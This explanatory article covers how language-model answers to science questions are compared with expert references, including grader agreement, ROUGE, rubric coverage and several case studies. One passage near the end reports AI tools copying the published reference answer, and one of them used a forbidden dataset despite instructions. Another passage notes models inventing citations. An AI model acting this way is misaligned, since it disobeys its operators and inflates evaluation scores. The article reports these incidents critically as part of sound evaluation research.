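# Comparing language-model answers with expert answers on technical science questions

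## What is compared, with what, and by whom

Language models such as ChatGPT answer technical science questions in several paragraphs, explaining a mechanism or summarizing a field. Computer scientists call this task long-form question answering. To judge a model's answer, called the candidate answer, researchers compare it with one written by a human expert, called the reference answer. They can use the reference answer as a standard for marking the candidate, or they can judge which of the two is better. Grading is hard because a good explanation has no single correct wording, and because an answer can mislead by leaving something out even when every sentence in it is true.

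Most benchmarks avoid the problem of omissions by asking questions with one right answer. A multiple-choice item might ask which part of a lithium-ion battery a solid-state battery replaces, with "the liquid electrolyte" among four options. A model that picks it gets full marks, but the item doesn't test whether the model would mention, if asked for an explanation, that such batteries are hard to manufacture. Omissions appear only when the answerer, rather than the test's writer, has to decide what is worth raising.

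Angel Yanguas-Gil and colleagues built an open-ended test partly for this reason. Their field is atomic layer deposition, a way of growing very thin films of material. *Evaluating generative AI for research using an open-ended benchmark* (2025), a news item from the American Institute of Physics, describes how they put 70 questions, from early graduate to advanced expert level, to ChatGPT 4o, a 2024 model, and rated each answer for quality, specificity, relevance and accuracy. The answers were mostly correct but weaker on the harder and more specific questions. Yanguas-Gil argued that conventional tests "miss other aspects such as the relevance or usefulness of the response". The test covered only one model in one narrow field. A hard enough multiple-choice test might also have shown that the model was weaker on difficult questions, but it could not have rated relevance and accuracy separately.

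### The five parts of a comparison

Any study that compares language-model answers with expert answers needs a question, a reference, candidate answers, a grader and a scoring rule. Two studies that look alike can differ in any of these, and their results then mean different things.

Questions can come from experts, search logs or public forums. Their date matters as well as their difficulty, because a model might already have seen the human answers to older questions in its training data. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, took their questions from two Reddit forums and used only posts from July to December 2021. The model they tested, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-002, was trained on data up to June 2021.

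The reference may be a full answer, a list of expected points (content that experts say a good answer should contain) or a published review. Graders can rank a full answer against a model's answer, which they can't do with a list, but a list shows which omissions lose marks.

The same model can give different answers depending on the prompt, the requested length and the use of retrieval (looking up documents and giving them to the model before it answers). Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3 for "a long answer" with examples and references where necessary, so their results concern GPT-3 under that instruction.

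Graders may be experts, paid members of the public (crowdworkers) or language models (model judges). Xu and colleagues hired experts in seven fields through a freelancing site. Each had at least a bachelor's degree in the field, a modest requirement, and earned $3.25 per question for 15 to 30 minutes of work. The researchers compared 50 of the experts' written justifications with 50 from crowdworkers who had graded WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered with the help of web pages. Experts mentioned factual correctness in 36 justifications and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the choice for experts 12 times and for crowdworkers 6 times. The crowdworkers relied more on conciseness and specific detail, which a reader can judge without knowing the subject. The two groups graded different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the obvious explanation that graders need to know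 the subject to notice what an answer leaves out.

The scoring rule turns judgments of the answers into a number. It may be a grade from one to five, a choice between two answers, or a rubric (a written list of criteria, often weighted).

### A constructed example: solid-state batteries for cars

The following example is constructed, and no model wrote either answer. The question is how solid-state lithium batteries work and how they might improve cars.

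A lithium battery moves lithium ions between two electrodes through an electrolyte, which in today's electric cars is a flammable liquid. These batteries typically store less than 300 watt-hours per kilogram, and most cars travel 300 to 500 km on a charge, according to *Tape Casting of LLZO Ceramic Separators*. The reference for the example is a list of eight expected points, five explanatory and three on challenges. Their content comes from *Solid electrolytes for practical all-solid-state lithium batteries*, a September 2026 review by Liu, Jamadon and colleagues. Answer A has 600 words and Answer B has 250.

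| | Expected point | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A solid that conducts lithium ions replaces the liquid electrolyte | yes | yes |
| 2 | Ions travel through the solid between the electrodes; a thinner or more conductive layer resists them less | yes | no |
| 3 | The solid can make a lithium-metal anode practical, in place of graphite | yes | yes |
| 4 | Such an anode can store more energy for the same weight, which gives a car more range | yes | yes |
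| 5 | Removing the flammable liquid lowers the risk of fire | yes | no |
| 6 | Challenge: solid surfaces lose contact as the battery cycles, and keeping them together may take external pressure | no | yes |
| 7 | Challenge: lithium can penetrate even a hard ceramic and short-circuit the cell | no | yes |
| 8 | Challenge: thin, defect-free electrolyte layers are hard to make at factory scale | no | no |

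Point 3 is appealing because lithium metal, as an anode material, can in theory hold about ten times as much charge per gram as graphite. *Metal Battery Anode* (Pan, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives 3,860 milliamp-hours per gram for lithium metal, and *Anode-Free All-Solid-State Batteries* gives 372 for graphite. The gain for the whole battery is far smaller because its other parts still have weight.

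The challenges take more explaining, and a fluent answer can easily skip over them. Unlike a liquid electrolyte, a solid one does not flow into gaps that open at an electrode. As the battery discharges, lithium leaves the anode and voids can form behind it. When the battery recharges, current concentrates at the remaining points of contact and lithium builds up unevenly. Liu and colleagues explain that clamping the cell helps, but heavy fixtures add mass to the battery pack and too much pressure makes the lithium creep. Point 7 contradicts an old intuition that a hard ceramic would block a soft metal. Electron microscopy of one ceramic has shown lithium filling the tips of cracks and stressing them until the material fractures. For manufacturing, Liu and colleagues suggest electrolyte layers thinner than roughly 50 micrometres as a practical target, and factories would have to keep these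 layers uniform across metre-scale sheets.

Another expert could defend a different list. This one omits cost, which plainly matters for cars. *Mechanically compliant and cost-effective 1.4Li2O-0.75ZrCl4-0.25AlCl3 solid electrolyte for all-solid-state batteries* cites a study by Pasta and colleagues that used cell parameters from the Volkswagen ID.3. They estimated that solid-state batteries would cost $158 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $126 for conventional ones. Even if the solid electrolyte were free, the
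solid-state figure would be $134. An answer that raised this would get no credit for it under the eight points. Lists also go out of date. In late October 2026 the Chinese battery maker CATL told investors that it expected small-scale production by 2027, as Gasgoo's *CATL* (2026) reported, and an expert writing after that might well expect an answer to include a timetable.

### Absolute scoring, side-by-side grading and blinding

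In absolute scoring, a grader judges each answer on its own, against a scale or a list. For example, in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), annotators saw one candidate answer with a reference answer and rated the candidate's correctness and informativeness. In side-by-side grading, the grader sees two answers to the same question and says which is better. An answer source's win rate is the share of these judgments it wins. Ties need to be reported separately because they change this figure. A source with 45 wins, 35 losses and 20 ties has won 45% of all judgments but 56% of the decided ones.

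The battery answers show what pairwise comparison and absolute scoring each record. A grader who sees A and B together has to weigh two missing explanations against two missing warnings, and decide whether 350 extra words help or burden the reader. One expert may choose A for its fuller explanation and another B for its warnings, but the verdict alone records neither reason. It also doesn't show whether the preferred answer is good. Absolute scores can rate explanation and challenges separately, although one grader may give an answer four out of five and another may give the same answer three.

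With either method, researchers can blind the graders by hiding who or what wrote each answer. This keeps a grader's opinion of language models, high or low, from biasing the grade. Removing names may not be enough, because length and habits of phrasing can still reveal that a model wrote the answer.

### How far graders agree: Cohen's kappa

Two graders who label answers "good" or "bad" by tossing coins will agree about half the time. Raw agreement therefore flatters them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

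κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* explains the fraction as the graders' agreement beyond chance, divided by what it would be if they agreed perfectly. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

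Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal, and disagree on 3, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 17/20, or 0.85. One doctor calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 and on "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.52. Kappa is then 0.33/0.48, or about 0.69.

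The correction matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two graders check 20 battery answers for any mention of manufacturing. One finds it in a single answer and the other finds it in two different ones. They again agree on 17 of 20, but now pₑ is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86, and kappa is about −0.07. They agree only on answers where neither found a mention. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest also measuring agreement on the positive label alone in such cases. That agreement is 0.80 for the obstetricians and would be zero here.

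With more than two graders, researchers use related formulas such as Fleiss' kappa. The experts hired by Xu and colleagues reached agreement of 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts valuing different qualities, not to bad grading. Asking only which answer is better makes each expert weigh those qualities privately.

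### From word overlap to rubrics

Early studies used no grader and counted shared words instead. ROUGE, a family of scores first used for tasks such as summarisation, measures how much wording a candidate answer shares with a reference answer. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. One common form doubles the length of that sequence and divides by the total number of words in the two texts. If the reference is "lithium grows through the ceramic and shorts the cell", the candidate "lithium never grows through the ceramic and never shorts the cell" contains all nine words in order and scores 18/20, or 0.90, although it states the opposite. The candidate "metal filaments pierce the hard separator until both electrodes touch" describes the same failure correctly but scores 2/19, or about 0.11, because it shares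 only the word "the".

In 2019 Angela Fan and colleagues introduced a large set of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and used ROUGE to score models on it. In 2021 Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues found ROUGE uninformative for open-ended answers. In 2023 Xu and colleagues tested 12 automatic metrics, including some that use language models to compare meaning, and found that none reliably predicted which answer experts would prefer. They urged researchers to replace the single overall score with separate grades for qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. Evaluators now do much of this separate grading with rubrics, in which experts list what an answer should contain and a person or a model judge checks for each item.

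In the 2023 study, experts made 260 side-by-side judgments on 140 pairs of answers. When they compared a GPT-3 answer with a highly upvoted Reddit answer, they chose GPT-3's 61.8% of the time, averaged over the seven fields. The figure was 90% in economics and law but 24.4% in history, where the human answers were long and complex. Most fields had only ten such pairs, and law had a single expert. The Reddit answers came from users whose expertise nobody had checked, so the result does not show that GPT-3 outdid experts.

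The finding about metrics is better supported. Xu and colleagues measured how often each metric gave the higher score to the answer the expert had chosen; chance would be 50%. ROUGE matched the expert's choice 58% of the time on 109 pairs, with a standard error close to five percentage points, so it was hardly distinguishable from chance. A rule that picks the longer answer, regardless of content, reached 68%, and the best metric, a GPT-3 model trained on human preferences, reached 69%. Pairs of experts agreed with each other 80% of the time. On an older set of comparisons between human and model answers, ROUGE fell to 43%.

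Word overlap is useful where the range of good answers is narrow. Xian and colleagues compared ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure, with human ratings for seven models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, its rank correlation with the human ratings ranged from −0.14 to 0.29 depending on the model, compared with 0.55 to 0.84 for a GPT-4 judge that graded in fine detail. On factual questions drawn from Wikipedia pages, ROUGE-L reached 0.44 to 0.75 and beat the detailed judge for all seven models. A question about how a technology works and what it might make possible is closer to the open-ended kind, since two good answers may have few phrases in common.

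## The human reference: what an expert answer can and cannot settle

Researchers who have moved beyond counting shared words use the expert's reference answer in three different ways. Some treat it as the best possible answer and mark a candidate down wherever it falls short or differs. Others take a set of expected points from it and count how many each candidate contains. Graders can also score it as one more answer alongside the candidates.

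The choice of how to use the expert's answer matters whenever a candidate answer includes something the expert left out, such as cost in the solid-state battery example. If the expert's answer serves as a checklist, the candidate gains no marks for discussing cost. If it serves as a ceiling, the candidate may even lose marks for departing from it. If the two answers compete, the candidate might win because it covers cost.

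### What each role assumes

An expert answer has to meet the strictest requirements when it is used as the ceiling for scores. It must be complete, current and correct, and no different answer can be equally good. If it is wrong or out of date, a model loses marks for being right. A hurried reference causes a less obvious problem. Because no model can score above it, a model that explains more than the expert did can get the same score as one that wandered off the subject.

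A checklist is just a list of points worth making, and candidates can make them in any order and any words. Each question in ScholarQA-CS, a computer-science test set, comes with one. Omitting a point hurts only the candidates that would have raised it. Including a false or outdated point is worse, because a candidate has to repeat the mistake to get full marks. Checklists also work poorly for questions with several good answers. If five experts each contribute the points they care about, the combined list may be longer than any answer a reader would want.

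Treating the expert's answer as a competitor to the model's assumes the least about the expert's answer. That answer can be incomplete or even wrong, but this approach depends most heavily on graders knowing enough to notice. ScholarQA-Multi, a related set that covers several sciences, includes expert-written answers that can be used this way. The results are hard to interpret, however. If a specialist wrote from memory in twenty minutes and the model searched the web, a win for the model is weak evidence of what the specialist knows.

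### Twelve experts on superconductivity

*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya et al., 2025) is the most thorough attempt to hold language models to a specialist standard. It examines whether they could guide a newcomer through the literature on superconductivity in cuprates, which are ceramics containing copper and oxygen. Cuprates conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than conventional superconductors, though still far below freezing. Physicists discovered this in 1986 and still disagree about the cause.

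The researchers began with 15 review articles recommended by experts and collected the papers those reviews cite. The newest review dated from 2020, so they added 28 more recent experimental papers, for a total of 3,279. They then used a language model to sort the papers into theory and experiment based on their titles and abstracts, and kept the 1,726 experimental ones. A panel of 12 experts wrote 67 questions with answers. Some of the questions have an agreed answer, and others involve conflicting measurements or rival interpretations.

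Six systems answered the questions in early December 2024. ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 could search the web. The other two, NotebookLM and a system the team built, worked from the 1,726 papers. NotebookLM is a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies. The team's system used Gemini 1.5 Flash to write the text and a separate component to find relevant figures.

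Nine experts each graded answers to a subset of the questions without seeing the systems' names. They gave 0 for bad, 1 for acceptable and 2 for good on each of four criteria: balance between perspectives, factual comprehensiveness, succinctness, and support from evidence. Two experts also graded the relevance of images from Perplexity and the custom system, the only systems that consistently supplied images. The researchers kept a grade only if the same expert had graded all the systems on that question and criterion, so that a strict expert could not lower the scores of just one system.

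NotebookLM did best. The table compares it with each other system and gives the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally good.

| NotebookLM compared with | Balance | Comprehensiveness | Succinctness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Perplexity | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
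| Claude 3.5 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.011 | under 0.001 |
| Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5 | under 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| Custom system | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.25 | under 0.001 |

NotebookLM had the higher score in every comparison on balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. The published accounts conflict on succinctness. Guo and colleagues put NotebookLM marginally ahead, but Venugopalan and Kim (2026), two members of the same team, call it the least succinct of the six in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*. The p-values don't show which model scored higher, but the second account seems more likely. Guo and colleagues leave succinctness out of their list of criteria on which NotebookLM significantly outperformed the others, which would be odd if NotebookLM had beaten ChatGPT on succinctness with a p-value of 0.003.

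Guo and colleagues conclude that grounding answers in a curated literature improves them, but the results for their custom system only partly support this. On comprehensiveness, it did not differ significantly from any of the four web-based systems. On evidence, NotebookLM differed far more sharply from the custom system than from ChatGPT, Perplexity or Gemini. Because the same experts graded every system's answers to the same questions, the custom system probably scored below those three. The case for curation therefore rests mostly on NotebookLM, which the researchers also told to write for a reader with a physics PhD, prefer experimental results and summarize the major points of view. They describe no such instructions for the web-based systems, so part of NotebookLM's lead on balance may come from the instruction to summarize the major points of view.

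Blinding was important because Google researchers helped run the study and NotebookLM is a Google product. The experts couldn't see the systems' names, but NotebookLM's answers had a heading for each perspective, so an expert may have learned to recognize them after a few questions.

The comprehensiveness criterion sets a very high ceiling, describing a complete answer as one "not missing any known experimental facts". The panel's own answers did not go through the blind grading, so nobody knows what a leading physicist would have scored. The study can rank the six systems against each other, but it can't show how far they are from a human expert.

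### Ten expected lines of evidence

One question shows what the panel had in mind. It asked for the evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, which is a transition between two phases at absolute zero that physicists reach by changing a material's composition. It also asked for experimental references and a concise answer. The panel expected ten lines of evidence:

- the effective mass of the electrons diverges, as quantum oscillations show
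- the specific heat has a peak at low temperature
- the Hall number, an estimate of how many charge carriers there are, has a peak when extrapolated to absolute zero
- the density of carriers crosses over from x to 1 + x, where x is the number added by changing the composition
- the material's response depends on the ratio of frequency to temperature
- the allowed electron states change from broken arcs to a full surface
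- X-ray diffraction gives the distances over which various kinds of order persist
- ultrasound measurements show kinks
- resistance rises in a straight line with temperature, starting from very low temperatures
- a temperature difference produces a large voltage at low temperature

Guo and colleagues report that even the best answers covered only a small subset of the panel's list. NotebookLM's closing summary gave four pieces of evidence. The straight-line resistance and the peak in specific heat are clearly on the list. A change in the Hall coefficient is arguably on it too, but a marker would have to decide whether it is close enough to either of the panel's two points about the Hall number. The fourth, an argument that electrons scatter at a rate close to a proposed universal limit, is not on the list and would earn no credit.

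The custom system also found the specific heat and the resistance. It then warned that magnetic correlations in one large group of cuprates do not spread without limit, even though a quantum critical point would lead one to expect that. The ten-point list leaves out this useful counterevidence because the question asked only for evidence in favor. Someone grading from the list would miss it, but an expert applying the panel's criterion of balance could reward it.

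The panel blamed text matching for how much the systems left out. Important papers were in the database but did not contain the phrase "quantum critical point", and the systems failed to connect them to the question as a physicist would. The request for a concise answer may also have contributed, since ten lines of evidence with references are hard to fit into a short reply. Asking the same question without that request would help separate the two explanations.

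The panel found the systems surprisingly competent overall. All six gave satisfactory numbers when an expert asked at what composition one compound's electronic structure undergoes a known change. They did worse when an answer depended on how the field had developed. Asked how electrons pair up in cuprates, NotebookLM cited early evidence for one pattern in a subgroup of the materials and mentioned other evidence for a different pattern. It didn't explain that the later work had revised the earlier view, even though that work was in the database. The experts also complained that the systems cited irrelevant papers and presented speculation as consensus, and they warned that the confident tone could mislead people from outside the field.

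Both systems were particularly weak with images. The custom system did better than Perplexity, which often returned sketches and artists' impressions, but neither could work from the data in a figure. One question was how large the vortices are in these superconductors. Vortices are small whirls of current that form in a magnetic field. Neither system returned the microscope image the panel wanted, which has a scale bar that lets a reader estimate a width of about 100 ångströms.

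### What newer models change

The scores are for products from December 2024. By the time Guo and colleagues wrote up the study in 2025, several panel members had noticed that newer models handled text better, though the team had the impression that these models still couldn't retrieve figures with data. Venugopalan and Kim's account, published in March 2026, uses the same December 2024 answers.

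A later study in the same field, *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026), gave language models a different task, which was to read highly cited superconductivity papers and score how strongly each supported nine proposed mechanisms. The models assigned some support in 5,446 papers, and the patterns matched much of what physicists already believe about which mechanism suits which family of materials. In a check on 50 papers, the scores changed little when the researchers reworded the prompt, and somewhat more when they switched models. This suggests that models can map a disagreement across thousands of papers. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and recording which theory a paper favors is easier than explaining to a newcomer how the evidence fits together.

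*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel to the panel's test. The researchers gave three tools all 102 articles used in a published human review of the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The tools were NotebookLM (which the researchers understood to be running Gemini 3.5), OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. Each tool wrote a synthesis on ten themes. Two experts rated each theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without knowing which tool had written the text.

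The complaints resemble those of the cuprate panel. An independent storm researcher rated the three syntheses between 3.6 and 3.8 for truthfulness but between 2.3 and 2.5 for insight. The other expert, who had led the human review, noted that none of the tools identified Spain as lying on the path of air arriving from Africa, which is central to the debate over where the plume originates. All three tools had the relevant articles. They also overstated agreement in the literature, although the prompt told them not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

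These results don't measure progress since 2024, because the field, prompts and graders all differ. The prompt may also have held the tools back. It heavily penalized unsupported statements but didn't reward justified interpretation, and Al Kalbani and colleagues think this made the tools cautious. The prompt also helped the tools, because four of the ten themes came from concerns raised in the human review. For those themes, the tools only had to discuss problems that the human reviewers had to find themselves. Even so, the results suggest that the panel's complaint about missing connections doesn't apply only to 2024 models.

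### Would two experts choose the same papers?

An expert answer is a more useful reference if a second expert would have given roughly the same one. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' reading lists with models' lists for eight research projects. For each project, one graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic chose up to 50 of the most important papers. Other students gave the project's background and goal to three mid-2025 systems: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The expert then marked which of the models' suggestions were irrelevant.

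| System | References suggested | Also chosen by the expert | Relevant, but not chosen by the expert | Irrelevant | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 219 | 17 | 118 | 84 | 4.3% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 157 | 18 | 119 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 325 | 11 | 157 | 157 | 2.2% |

The overlap is the number of shared references divided by the number of distinct references in the two lists combined, which makes it look especially small. The experts chose 194 references in all, and the models found between 5.7% and 9.3% of them. The matching rule lowers the figures further. Hell and colleagues counted a match only if the title was the same and both sides had put the paper in the same category, such as "review" or "recent". If an expert called a paper recent and the model filed it under "other", the model got no credit. The models also got many titles wrong, which could have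 hidden more matches.

The relevance judgments show that an expert's list can be a poor ceiling for judging a model's answer. Only 18 of Deep Research's 157 references (11%) were on the experts' list, but the same experts considered 137 of them (87%) relevant. The second figure somewhat overstates the model's success, because relevance is a looser test than a place among the 50 most important papers. Still, each system found more than a hundred references that the experts accepted but had not chosen. None of the three systems supplied as many relevant references as the experts' 194, so the experts' list, treated as a competing answer, would be incomplete but not beaten.

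In July 2026 Hell and colleagues reran one project, in theoretical cosmology, with a newer model, ChatGPT Pro 5.5. It suggested 40 references that the expert had not chosen, all of which existed and had the right titles, authors, years and journals. ChatGPT-4o had often got such details wrong. But each model found only four of the expert's 14 papers. The expert favoured foundational work in field theory, while both models stayed close to the cosmological applications. Hell and colleagues suggest that the project's original motivation may have led the expert to search more widely. If so, the expert used a motivation that was missing from the short project description given to the models.

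Each project had only one expert, so the study can't show whether a second would have agreed any better with the first. There is some evidence from medicine and public health, where researchers often review the same question more than once. *How explicable are differences between reviews* examines eight human reviews of a similar question about physical activity programs. The reviews included 28 studies in total, of which 22 appeared in only one review, four in two, and two in five.

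The overlap among those eight reviews can be measured on the same scale as the physics lists. Each of the 28 studies could have appeared in seven further reviews, which makes 196 possible repeats, and 12 of these (6%) occurred. For two lists, the same calculation gives exactly the overlap figure that Hell and colleagues use. So these human reviewers overlapped with each other about as little as the best of the three models overlapped with the physicists.

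Other reviews show similar differences, with some complications. *Interventions to Optimize Medication Management in Older Adults* covers 71 human reviews, and 60.1% of the possible pairs had no study in common, though some of that is to be expected because their subjects differed. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, two information specialists repeated the published search strategies of ten health reviews, whereas the physicists had no such strategies to follow. The number of records the specialists retrieved still differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 of 43 searches for one and 21 of 43 for the other.

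Low overlap with a single expert is therefore weak evidence against a model, although two cosmologists might disagree less than the eight public-health teams did. A better design would have two or three experts choose papers independently, and would report how much their choices overlap before comparing any of them with the model's.

### When the yardstick is the team's own paper

In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues judged models against a review their own group had published. The review covered actinium-225, a radioactive substance that doctors attach to a molecule that targets prostate cancer cells. The researchers tested the models in February and April 2025 on three tasks: finding the studies, extracting their data and writing the review. They used simple prompts to see how well the models would work for a team with no special skill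 in prompting.

The human review included 18 studies. In April, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 13 of them, ChatGPT o4-mini-high found 9, Grok 3 found 8, Mistral's Le Chat found 3 and DeepSeek R1 found 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not attempt the search because it had no access to the medical database PubMed. Some models had improved quickly; in February, an earlier Gemini had found none of the 18 and invented 30 papers.

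Data extraction went better. The researchers gave the models the 18 articles and compared the resulting tables with their own table of 198 entries. DeepSeek R1 got 93% of the entries right in April and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91%, but ChatGPT o4-mini-high got only 50%. The same version of Claude scored 92% in February and 82% in April, so the score from a single run can be off by ten points.

For the writing task, the models received the articles along with the human team's tables and figures. Five reviewers judged each section of the drafts by how closely it matched the published paper. They rated a section appropriate if at least 70% of it agreed with the paper and inappropriate if more than half of it differed. Only some of the titles reached the 70% standard. The drafts were generally very short and often lacked elements that reporting guidelines require. But under this rule no draft could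 be rated better than the published paper, and a discussion section that drew different but defensible conclusions from the same 18 studies would also have failed.

The title's claim that humans are superior goes further than this design allows. The human team found 18 of 18 studies because its own selection defined the correct answer. Nobody measured how many studies it had missed or how a second team would have scored. A smaller test, in which a customized version of ChatGPT rated each study's risk of bias, also lacked a second human team. ChatGPT agreed with the researchers 56% of the time, with a kappa of 0.29. Sollini and colleagues call this poor agreement and attribute it to the model's weak grasp of context. But risk of bias is a matter of judgment, so we would need the kappa between two human teams to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the model.

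Sollini and colleagues acknowledge that they may have favored their own work. They chose it because they had all the raw data, and they note that three of the reviewers had not written the original paper. The meteorology study offers a small check on this concern, since one of its two graders had led the human review and the other had no part in it. The lead author gave higher ratings and put Claude Code clearly ahead, with averages of 4.3 for Claude Code, 3.7 for NotebookLM and 3.3 for Codex. The independent expert gave all three between 2.8 and 2.9, which barely separates them. Having led the human review did not make this grader harsh, but with only one person on each side, the gap may only reflect different ways of using a five-point scale.

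A model may also find a published reference and copy from it. When Sollini and colleagues asked Grok 3 to extract data, it found their review online and presented the table from it, so they could not score the task. In 2026, NotebookLM's search used the public dataset behind the Spanish plume review, although Al Kalbani and colleagues had instructed it not to, and they excluded that run. Both teams noticed, but a model whose copying went undetected would have received a high score.

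The people who wrote a reference may also have had resources that the models lacked. Library access accounted for most of the apparent gap between the human reviewers and two tools, Codex and Claude Code, in the search for Spanish plume articles. Without a university library login, Codex found 42 of the 102 articles and Claude Code found 15. After one of the researchers signed in, the same tools with the same prompt found 82 and 79.

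## Coverage: how much of the expected content an answer contains

Coverage is the share of expected points that an answer contains. Statisticians call this kind of measure recall. If a list has n points, and cᵢ is 1 when the answer contains point i and 0 when it doesn't, then

coverage = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

In the constructed battery example, Answer A and Answer B each contain five of the eight expected points, so both have a coverage of 5/8, or about 0.63. But A omits all three challenges, while B omits one challenge and two explanatory points. A marker who thinks the challenges matter more can give every point a weight, wᵢ:

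weighted coverage = (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

If each challenge counts double, the total weight is 5 + 2 × 3 = 11. A still earns 5, and B earns 3 + 2 × 2 = 7.

| Weighting | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| All points equal | 5/8 = 0.63 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Challenges count double | 5/11 = 0.45 | 7/11 = 0.64 |
| Explanatory points count double | 10/13 = 0.77 | 8/13 = 0.62 |

Here the ranking depends only on the weights. B scores higher if the challenges get any extra weight, and A does if the explanations do. A study that reports weighted coverage should therefore also give the unweighted figure, so that readers can see whether the weights change the ranking.

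Some markers also allow cᵢ to be a fraction. For example, a marker could give half a point to an answer that mentions that solid-state cells need external pressure but doesn't explain that the pressure keeps the surfaces together. Partial marks help with borderline cases, such as when it is unclear whether a remark about the Hall coefficient matches one of the ten expected lines of evidence in the superconductivity study. However, two markers may disagree about the size of the fraction.

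### Building a ScholarQA-CS rubric

Coverage depends on how experts write the list of expected content. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) describe this process for ScholarQA-CS in *OpenScholar*. Computer scientists with PhDs first wrote 100 questions, each intended to require several papers to answer. Other annotators then wrote the rubrics.

An annotator first spent about 40 minutes on Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar, without help from any language model, and wrote down the "key ingredients" of a good answer. Each ingredient was one to four sentences long. In one example from the instructions, an answer should define two kinds of language model near the beginning and detail their technical differences. The annotator supported each ingredient with quotes from the literature, each under 150 words and with a link.

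Annotators labeled each ingredient as must-have or nice-to-have. An answer would be misleading or incomplete without a must-have ingredient. A nice-to-have ingredient is helpful, but a short answer could omit it.

The annotator opened a second document only after finishing this first draft. It contained answers to the same question from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Perplexity Pro and an unpublished prototype based on Claude 3.5. The annotator spent another 20 to 50 minutes reading these answers and could add, change or delete ingredients. The annotator could also paste a passage from a model's answer as a supporting quote, without linking to a source. The finished lists have an average of 4.4 ingredients, each with an average of 4.4 quotes.

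Showing annotators the models' answers helps because an expert with 40 minutes will forget things, but the resulting standard is no longer purely human. If an annotator adds a point after reading GPT-4o's answer, GPT-4o is likely to get credit for it. Asai and colleagues later scored GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro with these rubrics. Neither did especially well (45.0 and 40.0 out of 100), so any advantage was not enough to give either the top score. Comparing the lists before and after this step would show how much the models contributed.

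The list makes up 60% of the final score. A model judge rates how fully the answer includes each ingredient, from 0 to 1, and a must-have counts twice as much as a nice-to-have. The other 40% comes from criteria that are the same for every question: length, expertise, citations and excerpts from sources.

Suppose a question has three must-have ingredients and one nice-to-have, for a total weight of 7. One answer contains two of the must-haves and half of the nice-to-have, so its content score is 4.5/7, or 0.64. It has plenty of citations and excerpts and gets 0.9 on the general criteria. Its total is 0.6 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.75. A second answer contains every ingredient but has no citations or excerpts, and gets 0.3 on the general criteria. Its total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. The first answer scores higher even though it lacks a must-have ingredient, which makes it misleading or incomplete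 by the annotators' definition.

In the main result, GPT-4o scored 45.0 on its own and 57.7 as part of OpenScholar, a system that retrieves passages from scientific papers and has the model revise its draft. Asai and colleagues call the score "correctness", but it combines coverage with presentation. They note that systems without citations or excerpts tend to score low even when they do relatively well on the other criteria. Some of the 12.7-point gain may therefore come from OpenScholar's excerpts, and the overall score doesn't show how much.

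### Two annotators and two lists

To see how much the scores depend on who writes the rubric, Asai and colleagues had two annotators write separate rubrics for 10 of the questions. They scored the four systems' answers with each rubric and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. The average correlation was 79.3 with the general criteria and 59.5 without them, on a scale where 100 means the two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

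The drop happens because both annotators' rubrics share the same general criteria. An answer with good citations scores well on these criteria no matter who wrote the list, which raises the correlation between the two totals. Even if the two lists produced unrelated content scores, the totals would have a correlation of about 31, assuming the general scores varied independently of the content scores and by the same amount. Agreement on content alone is moderate, at 59.5, so a model that leads on one annotator's list could easily trail on the other's.

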